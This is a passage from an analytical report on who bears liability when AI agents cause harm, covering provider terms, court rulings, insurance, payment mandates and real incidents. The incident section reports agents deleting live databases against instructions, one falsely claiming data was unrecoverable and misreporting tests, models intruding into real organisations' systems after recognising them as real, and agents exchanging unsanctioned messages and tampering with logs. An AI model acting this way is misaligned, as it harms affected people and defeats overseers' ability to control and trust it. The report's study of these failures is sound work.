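| Disclaims liability | The provider offers the agent "as is" | The user bears it, where the law allows |
| Caps liability | The provider pays no more than a year's fees | The user bears everything above the cap |
| Accepts liability | The deployer promises to repay customers for any leak | The deployer bears it, within the terms of the promise |
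| Indemnifies | The provider agrees to cover claims that outsiders bring against the deployer | The victim's claim stays the same, but one company reimburses the other |
| Insures | The deployer buys cover for its agent's errors | The insurer pays, up to a limit |
| Declares conformity with law | The provider signs a statement that the agent meets the AI Act | None directly |
| Commits publicly | The provider pledges to have outsiders audit its models | None directly, though breaking the pledge may support a claim that it misled people |

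### What two leading providers offer their users

In their consumer terms in force in late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both put most of the risk of an agent's mistakes on the user. Anthropic warned that "Actions", its term for what its AI does on a user's behalf, "may not be error free or operate as you intended", and told users not to rely on them without checking. OpenAI told users that any use of output was at their "sole risk" and that they should evaluate it, with human review where appropriate.

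This advice suits a chatbot better than an agent, because a chatbot's user can read an answer before relying on it, while an agent's user may not see an email until the agent has sent it.

Both companies also capped any liability that remained after the disclaimers. Anthropic's cap was the amount the user had paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever was greater. OpenAI's had the same $100 minimum but was based on what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If an agent destroyed $5,000 worth of work, a user who paid $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, and might recover nothing. Both companies acknowledged in their terms that local law could override these limits.

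Burgess argues that once users accept such terms, they become responsible for safe use, and the provider stays responsible only for serious bugs. He concedes that people often agree "with only half a thought", long before anything goes wrong. His argument covers the agreement between user and provider, so it doesn't settle what either of them owes the person whose details leaked.

Providers have been more generous about copyright. In 2023 OpenAI promised to defend business customers against claims that its models' output infringed copyright, and to pay the costs. But its business terms that year also required customers to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims about applications they had built with its models. If the email company had built its agent with OpenAI's models under those terms, and the victim of the leak had sued both companies, the email company would probably have had to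 pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own.

### Why disclaimers fail against consumers and outsiders

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with that rule. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt filed a claim with British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, using a screenshot of the conversation as evidence.

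In February 2024, the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected what it understood to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

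In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) sees the Air Canada decision as a potential precedent for a duty of care over chatbots. However, the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't settle what effect a written disclaimer has. Air Canada argued that its conditions of carriage protected it, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

A German case concerned people who were not even using the product. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The regional court in Munich ordered Google on 28 May 2026 to stop repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court gave three reasons for treating the summaries as Google's own content and not as search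 results:

- They answered in their own words and with their own structure.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims, so they would have had no adequate remedy if Google were not responsible.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a casual reader may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that the feature would lose much of its use if people had to verify every answer. It also noted that the summaries carried no hint that they might be unreliable. The judgment therefore shows that general awareness of AI's mistakes doesn't protect a company, but the court didn't decide what effect a prominent warning would have. A clause in Google's terms of service would have helped even less, since the publishers were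 complaining about what Google had told other people.

The court didn't settle whether Google would have been liable before anyone told it about the error. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and a similar summary still appeared on 10 February. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

An appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026 in a case against the cosmetic medicine company Aesthetify. The company's chatbot had credited its managing directors with specialist medical titles they did not hold, a claim that appeared nowhere else on its website. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. This judgment isn't final either, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale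 Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Google has since lost another case, which Pfitzer (2026) describes in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. When a user entered a doctor's name and the German word for suspension from work, Google's AI Mode described a criminal conviction that belonged to a different former professor. The doctor complained, but Google declined to act, and a court in Aachen then barred the false answers in emergency proceedings.

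Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that companies must now answer for whatever their generative systems tell the public. That goes beyond what the courts have decided. In June 2026 a Berlin court refused to stop Google's AI summaries from comparing a manufacturer's perfumes with cheap imitations. The court reasoned that Google neither steered the content nor gave the impression that the summaries were part of its own commercial communication (Beckmann 2026, *LG Berlin II*). It was applying trade mark law, under which liability depends on whether a company has used a mark in its own business, so the decision doesn't directly contradict the one in Munich. But it shows that a summary can count as a company's own statement for one legal purpose and not for another.

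Companies that use chatbots and agents could have a lot at stake. Schneier calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and a 10% error rate. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors also harm nobody. But if a company operating at that scale becomes liable for errors as soon as it publishes them, it can't rely on correcting them one complaint at a time.

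Article 15 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive prevents manufacturers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to a person injured by a defective product. If an agent that controls a boiler injures someone because of a defect, a clause that caps the maker's liability at $100 has no effect on that person's claim. The directive does not cover financial losses or privacy harms, but a separate EU law on unfair contract terms stops companies from holding consumers to significantly unbalanced clauses.

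### Why they tend to hold between businesses

Courts are more willing to enforce a cap on liability when both sides are companies that could have negotiated. Two English cases about ordinary software show how courts decide whether to enforce one.

| | *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001) | *St Albans v ICL* (1996) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | A computer retailer | A local council |
| What went wrong | A business system performed badly | A program overstated the population, so the council set its local tax too low |
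| Loss claimed or found | About £5.5 million claimed | About £1.3 million found at trial |
| Supplier's cap | The price, about £105,000 | £100,000 |
| Result | The court upheld the cap | The court struck it down |

English courts consider whether a clause capping liability was reasonable. In *Watford*, both companies were experienced, had similar bargaining power and had negotiated the terms. In *St Albans*, the council had little choice, while ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. An email company that bought its model on a provider's standard terms might find *St Albans* more useful, but it would have to show that it had no real alternative. American courts also usually enforce caps between businesses, with exceptions such as deliberate wrongdoing.

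This can leave a deployer owing its customers more than it can recover from its provider. Suppose the email company guarantees to compensate its customers in full, and pays its provider €30,000 a year under a contract that caps liability at one year's fees. A fault in the model then leaks the details of 100 customers, who lose €2,000 each. The company owes its customers €200,000 but can recover at most €30,000, so it bears at least €170,000 of a loss it didn't cause.

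The Product Liability Directive lets companies divide the cost in this way once the injured person has been able to claim in full. It also lets a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product agree not to seek repayment from that firm.

### When carmakers accept liability

Carmakers have gone further than AI providers in accepting liability for automated systems, although for much narrower tasks.

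| Maker and year | What it accepted | Conditions | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo, 2015 | "Full liability" | The car is in autonomous mode | No car with such a mode was on sale to private buyers by the end of 2025 |
| Mercedes-Benz, 2022 | Responsibility while its Drive Pilot system drives | Suitable stretches of motorway, at first up to 60 km/h; the driver takes over when the car asks | The limit in Germany rose to 95 km/h in 2025, but the revised S-Class of January 2026 came without the system |
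| BYD, 2025 | Losses while the car parks itself | Cars in China with its God's Eye system; automated parking only | The promise took effect in July 2025 |

Volvo's promise is the broadest and still stands, but it has cost the least because nothing has triggered it. Håkan Samuelsson, then Volvo's chief executive, made it while urging the United States to adopt national rules for self-driving cars. Volvo later announced a feature that would let drivers stop supervising on motorways, but in 2025 it dropped the laser sensor it had planned to use for that feature.

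Mercedes made its promise about Drive Pilot, a product that people could buy. The company would not necessarily bear all liability, despite reports that it would. Under German law, the car keeper's insurer compensates the victim of a crash whoever was driving, and may then seek repayment from Mercedes if the system was defective. A driver who ignored a request to take over could still be at fault. The promise presumably still applies to cars that already have Drive Pilot, but Mercedes has stopped extending it to new S-Class buyers.

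BYD's promise is the easiest for an owner to use. Owners take the claim to BYD's after-sales service instead of their own insurer, so their premiums don't rise. Parking accidents happen at walking pace and mostly damage bodywork, so the cost is predictable.

The promises by Mercedes and BYD depend on a clear boundary between what the system does and what the driver does. Office agents lack such a boundary with their users, so a provider that accepted liability for "the agent's mistakes" would often dispute whether the agent or a vague instruction caused the mistake.

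### Why a costly promise can signal quality

A promise to pay for failures can help buyers judge a product they can't inspect. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can reveal hidden quality if it is harder or more expensive for those who lack that quality. A promise of compensation meets this condition because the maker of a less reliable product has to pay more often.

Suppose one maker's agent fails once in 10,000 uses and another's fails once in 1,000, and each failure costs the user $20,000. A promise to cover the whole loss costs the safer maker $2 per use on average and the riskier one $20. If buyers will pay $5 more per use for an agent that comes with the promise, the safer maker gains $3 per use by offering it and the riskier one loses $15. Only the safer maker has a reason to make the promise, so a buyer who sees it can infer which agent is safer without testing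 either.

In general, a maker gains from the promise if

p × E < R

where p is the chance of failure per use, E is what the maker expects to pay for each failure, and R is the extra revenue per use. With R at $5, the riskier maker is better off staying silent only if E is above $5,000. The safer one gains only if E is below $50,000. The promise separates the two makers between those figures and stops doing so outside them.

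A cap on compensation can bring E below the lower figure. If both makers cap compensation at $1,000, the promise costs one maker 10 cents per use and the other $1. Both gain by making the promise, so the buyer can't use it to tell which agent is safer.

Exclusions and problems of proof can have the same effect even when a promise has no cap. Suppose the small print excludes half of all failures, and only one in five users with a covered failure can prove that the agent was at fault. The riskier maker then expects to pay $2,000 per failure, or $2 a use, and can profitably copy the safer maker's promise. By making claims easier to prove, a log also makes the promise more expensive for a maker whose agent often fails.

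Insolvency also weakens the signal. Over a million uses, the riskier maker would owe $20 million. If it has only $2 million and has already paid the extra $5 million in revenue to its owners, it can go bankrupt and leave most customers unpaid. The owners still gain $3 million overall, unless a court makes them return the money. A full guarantee from a small start-up may therefore be weaker evidence than a partial one from a company that can certainly pay.

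The reasoning also assumes that companies know how often their agents fail. A company that wrongly believes its agent is safe will make the promise in good faith, and one with rich investors may accept losses for years to win customers.

The lack of a promise also doesn't prove that an agent is bad. The carmakers promised to cover tasks with limited losses, while a general-purpose agent might tidy a folder for one $20-a-month subscriber and ruin a million-dollar contract for another. A provider could refuse to cover a loss that large even if its agent almost never failed. It could more easily guarantee specific tasks up to a stated amount, as BYD did with parking.

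### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance can cover claims if the maker runs out of money. If the insurer examines the agent and charges more for one that fails more often, the premium can also give buyers an outside estimate of the agent's failures, from a company that loses money when the estimate is too low. In the example above, a fair premium before the insurer's costs and profit would be about $2 a use for the safer agent and about $20 for the riskier one. However, insurers rarely publish such figures.

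Some insurers offer cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A policy might cover losses from a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, which requires measuring how well the system worked at the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard.

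Many general insurers have instead moved toward excluding AI claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. It would exclude almost any claim connected with the use of AI. An email company that tells customers it has liability insurance may therefore not be covered for what its agent does.

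Insurers are cautious partly because a single fault can affect many customers at once. Car crashes are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will have to pay for. But thousands of companies may run agents on the same model, and a bad update could make all those agents fail on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mishap that caused 10,000 losses at once.

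Insurance can also reduce the incentive to take care. If an insurer pays for every leak and never changes the premium, the email company saves nothing by halving the number of leaks. Insurers usually respond by making the insured company pay the first part of each loss and by raising the premium after claims.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Visa has announced a partnership with OpenAI on shopping agents. Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an agent buys something its user doesn't want. If it won't, he sees no reason for anyone to trust the system.

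American law already limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, and the big card networks usually reduce it to zero. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone who gives an agent their card to shop with has given it some authority, so a bank might argue that even a foolish purchase was authorised.

Newer payment schemes are designed to record the limits of that authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what the user allowed. If the user is present, they sign a mandate for the specific basket of goods. If they want the agent to buy something later without them, they sign an instruction with limits such as a maximum price.

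An advance mandate for an office chair costing up to €200 would help in some disputes more than others:

| What the agent buys | What the mandate shows | Who would probably bear the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An office chair for €350 | The agent exceeded its limit | Not the user |
| A dining chair for €180 | The price was allowed, but perhaps not the product | Disputed |
| An ugly office chair for €190 | The agent stayed within its authority | The user, unless the shop takes it back |

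The mandate supplies evidence, but the card network's rules, the contracts and consumer law still determine who pays. Even if the user succeeds in the first case, that doesn't settle whether the agent's provider, the bank or the shop should absorb the €350. A shop that delivered the chair in good faith could lose the money if the bank reversed the payment. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in the same month, the shop remains the official seller and handles returns and refunds. Buyers can therefore complain to the shop as usual, but the shop may have to deal with mistakes made by someone else's agent.

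### Declarations and pledges that promise no compensation

Under Article 47 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration must identify the system and the provider, list any technical standards the provider relied on, and state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". The provider must keep the declaration available to authorities for ten years. Like the other duties for high-risk systems, this one starts in December 2027 for most uses.

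For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider checks its own system and no outsider confirms the result. The declaration of conformity stops the provider from claiming later that compliance was somebody else's job, but it doesn't promise to compensate anyone. Breaches of a provider's duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A person rejected by a hiring agent would still need a separate legal basis for a claim, but the declaration would show which company had vouched for the agent.

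The White House Accord on Super Intelligence imposes even less. President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, after several of these companies had disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

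- Each company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories agreed to have their controls audited but did not agree to pay anyone if those controls fail. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks nevertheless said the companies were "accepting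 responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

The fourth layer, a board committee in direct contact with the auditors, could be the most useful if companies take it seriously. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More monitoring would not have solved that problem, because employees had already warned executives. Such a committee might have forced them to respond. But the accord leaves each company to set up its own committee, and outsiders may never learn what the committee was told.

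A company that makes a public pledge still takes some legal risk. If it advertised that independent auditors check its controls and then hired none, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. It is uncertain whether the commission would do so. Duball notes that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

Anthropic was more guarded with investors than the accord's language suggests. Duball cites a Reuters report that Anthropic warned, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of errors by autonomous systems that could have real-world consequences. Companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects to lose such cases. But investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, whereas the accord gives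 nobody a right to sue if a company abandons the four layers.

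## What have logs and liability statements done in real incidents?

Several companies have published detailed accounts of incidents in which agents caused damage. The relevant facts in each case are what the system recorded, who held the record, how long it went unread, who accepted responsibility and who paid. Two court cases, one about a car and one about accounting software, show what can happen when such records become evidence.

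### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

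Nobody disputes what the agent did. Crane published the exact command, and Abdelwahab quotes the same one in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written on behalf of Railway, which hosted the database. But the command doesn't show who was at fault. It carried a valid credential that PocketOS had created for another job, and Railway's system accepted it as it would have accepted the same command from a person. Crane says every Railway credential gave full access. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose.

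They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed the newest recoverable copy was three months old, and after 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway later restored all the data.

Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession. Investigators could check some of it, such as the admission that nobody had asked for a deletion, against the session transcript. The claim about guessing is weaker evidence, since Hao and colleagues found that models often give wrong reasons for their actions.

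An earlier case shows the danger of relying on an agent's account. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's restore function anyway and it worked. Lemkin also reported that the agent had invented users and misreported test results.

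Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones automatically. Railway changed its system so that customers can undo such deletions within 48 hours. Tom's Hardware reads Railway's post as admitting some fault, but the post doesn't mention compensation. Crane, who blamed both Cursor and Railway, had by then contacted lawyers.

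Much of the immediate harm fell on people who had never chosen to use an agent. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, which survived because they were stored in other systems.

### Anthropic's unread transcripts

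Lemkin and Crane noticed the damage themselves, but Anthropic discovered a series of incidents only when it reviewed transcripts of its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began the review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected the intrusions.

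The transcripts were good enough to reconstruct events from months before, and a search of 141,006 test runs found those events in about a day. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. At the end of August, it described a new program that monitors logs in real time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

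The transcripts also contained the models' reasoning, which helped Anthropic to tell three kinds of behaviour apart:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether its actions would have real effects, then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation.
- A research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

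A list of actions would have shown that the research model stopped, but not that the other two had considered that they might be doing real harm. This is a good reason to keep reasoning traces, even though a trace can leave out some of what influenced a model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for relevant transcripts relied on an AI agent, which overlooked some of them. Staff found the overlooked transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

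Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but no person could check so many transcripts, so the result depends on the first scan and on the judgement of a model from the same family as those under investigation.

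Anthropic also changed its interpretation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had wrongly been told they had no internet access. In September it judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. People can disagree about fault even when the record is nearly complete, so it is important that people outside the company can read it. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, and allows its staff to share confidential information with the investigators.

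The July report says that Anthropic is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is generous to Irregular, the testing partner whose misunderstanding with Anthropic had left the tests connected to the internet. But the statement is about fixes, and the report doesn't offer to pay for the two organisations' losses, though it says that Anthropic was helping them repair the damage.

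### A false tip in Philadelphia

In a less serious incident on 18 July 2026, another Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

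Anthropic and the police both had a record of the tip, but the police had no reason to look for theirs. The spam filter prevented harm that neither record would have stopped. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead while Anthropic had the evidence that it was false.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this kind of mistake with three others and says that the cases it identified had "minimal real-world impact". It leaves the affected organisations unnamed, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are fair reasons, but without the names, outsiders will find it hard to check the company's judgement of the impact. The Philadelphia police made their own statement, so the public could compare two accounts.

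The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm. Stanciuc quotes its warning against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning included no deadline for notifying those affected.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Reports from the two companies make it possible to compare what their records contained with what people understood at the time.

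| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An OpenAI agent leaves the first message for other agents, which were supposed to work separately |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes the tests |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
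| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they have been investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The alert came 68 days after the first message. OpenAI's staff had seen part of the problem by late May, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its significance was not apparent to the leaders handling the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. More detailed logs would not have fixed this unless they had also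 changed who read them and whom those readers told.

Hugging Face's records revealed the attack more clearly than they identified the attacker. When Hugging Face disclosed the incident, it wrote that the model behind it was "still not known" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI's technical report describes how the companies connected the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. Neither company's records had been enough on their own to make the connection.

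Another weakness of OpenAI's records was that the agents tried to tamper with logs, according to Ryan Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A record that an agent can reach needs a copy that the agent can't reach, or at least tamper-evident protection.

Outsiders examined some of the evidence. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces a summary by METR, according to which three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen, which let them study how the agents behaved during the attack. Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings in May therefore comes from OpenAI.

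OpenAI identified its own models as the cause within two days of the alert, which was quick compared with the other cases (OpenAI, 2026). In its first statement, the company offered Hugging Face help with the investigation and access to OpenAI's security tools, but did not mention compensation.

### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

The companies in these incidents volunteered much of the evidence, but in *Benavides v. Tesla* the injured side had to find out that the evidence existed. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

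Minutes after the crash, the car sent a recording of it to Tesla's servers. When Angulo and the Benavides family sued, Tesla said it didn't have the data. The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that an expert for the plaintiffs recovered data from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later acknowledged in court that it had held the recording all along. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied that it had deliberately hidden anything.

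The jury saw the recovered data at a trial in Miami in the summer of 2025. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the car had detected obstacles ahead and had neither braked nor warned the driver. Tesla could point out that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the resulting award of about $243 million. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

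Nobody can tell from a verdict how much one piece of evidence counted. But the plaintiffs might never have obtained the chip's data if the chip had been destroyed in the crash or if they had been unable to pay an expert to read it. Few people could justify that expense in a claim over a lost folder or a leaked email, and if the agent runs entirely on a company's servers, there is no chip for them to examine.

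### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office scandal arose because courts trusted a company's records too readily. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for post office branches, falsely showed money missing. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other prosecutors used its records to convict more than 900 people who ran branches, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, although she had challenged Horizon's reliability at her trial.

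Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer record in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't.

A defendant could in theory supply that evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and the Post Office resisted disclosing it until about 550 sub-postmasters sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, and that some of these changes could look as if the sub-postmaster had made them.

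The civil case settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants only about £12 million. Most of the money since then has come from the state, which owns the Post Office. By the end of 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. Fujitsu said in 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute. That year, Parliament took the unusual step of quashing hundreds of convictions by legislation.

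The presumption itself has been harder to change, and it still applied at the end of 2025. From January to April that year, the Ministry of Justice collected evidence on how criminal courts should treat records produced by software. It proposed to leave out routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings, because a full inquiry into every phone and machine would slow down ordinary trials.

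American courts have no single equivalent, but their rules also make computer records easy to introduce as evidence. Since 2017, a party in a federal case has been able to authenticate a computer record with a written certificate from a qualified person, and to authenticate a copy by its hash. These methods help show where a record came from and that a copy is accurate, but not that the contents are true.

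In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published a proposal for a new rule on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707. If a party offered machine output without an expert witness, and that output would normally need one, the court would have to apply the same reliability tests as for an expert, such as whether the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. The public could comment until February 2026, and on this timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

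Rule 707 would probably cover a program that analysed an agent's log and concluded which component had caused the harm. It might not cover the log itself, because an entry such as "email sent at 14:02" is hardly an expert opinion. Horizon's branch accounts might have fallen outside the rule for the same reason. A party who doubts an agent's log would still need access to error reports, software versions and a second record to test it.

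### What the cases show

The cases differ most in who held the decisive record and how long it took to reach someone who could use it.

| Case | Who held the decisive record | Time before it came to light | What the injured side received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | PocketOS and Railway | Minutes | Its data |
| Replit | Replit | Soon after the deletion | His data and the promise of a refund |
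| Anthropic's hacking tests | Anthropic | Up to seven months | Notification, and help with repairs for at least two organisations |
| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic and the police website | 81 days | Notification |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face, each in part | Nine days after the first commands on its servers | Help with the investigation and access to security tools |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Tesla | Years | A jury award of about $243 million against Tesla |
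| Horizon | Fujitsu and the Post Office | Up to two decades | Quashed convictions and compensation, mostly from the state |

In the agent cases, the records were usually enough to establish what had happened, but getting someone to read them was harder. An outside event often gave people a reason to look. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, and METR's review led to the discovery of the fourth incident. In several cases, a second record held by someone else also helped. These records included a payment history, Hugging Face's evidence and a chip in a wrecked car.

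*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a remark by Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trail later showed it doing what people had told it to do. The Anthropic tests partly fit this, since the company had told its models to break into a target. The PocketOS incident doesn't, because nobody asked for a deletion. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had been given. OpenAI's agents went beyond their access, but people at OpenAI made the choices that allowed this, such as running the tests with reduced safeguards.

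Statements of responsibility made less difference to who paid. After the agent incidents, companies mostly announced repairs, and Replit promised a refund. The large sums in the table came from a jury and a government, after years of litigation. It is too early to say whether the victims of the 2026 incidents will do better. Companies may have settled claims privately.

Publicised incidents over-represent dramatic failures, companies that kept records and victims who could attract attention. A data leak by an agent at a company without logs may never be publicised, and neither will a log that helped someone fix a small fault. These incidents therefore can't show how often logs work or how often companies compensate people.

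Publicity may also affect the outcome. Crane's post about PocketOS spread widely, and Railway recovered the data. Another Railway customer had lost a database eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told that customer that a deletion made in this way was immediate and permanent.

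## Do logs and promises of liability make people trust agents, and should they?

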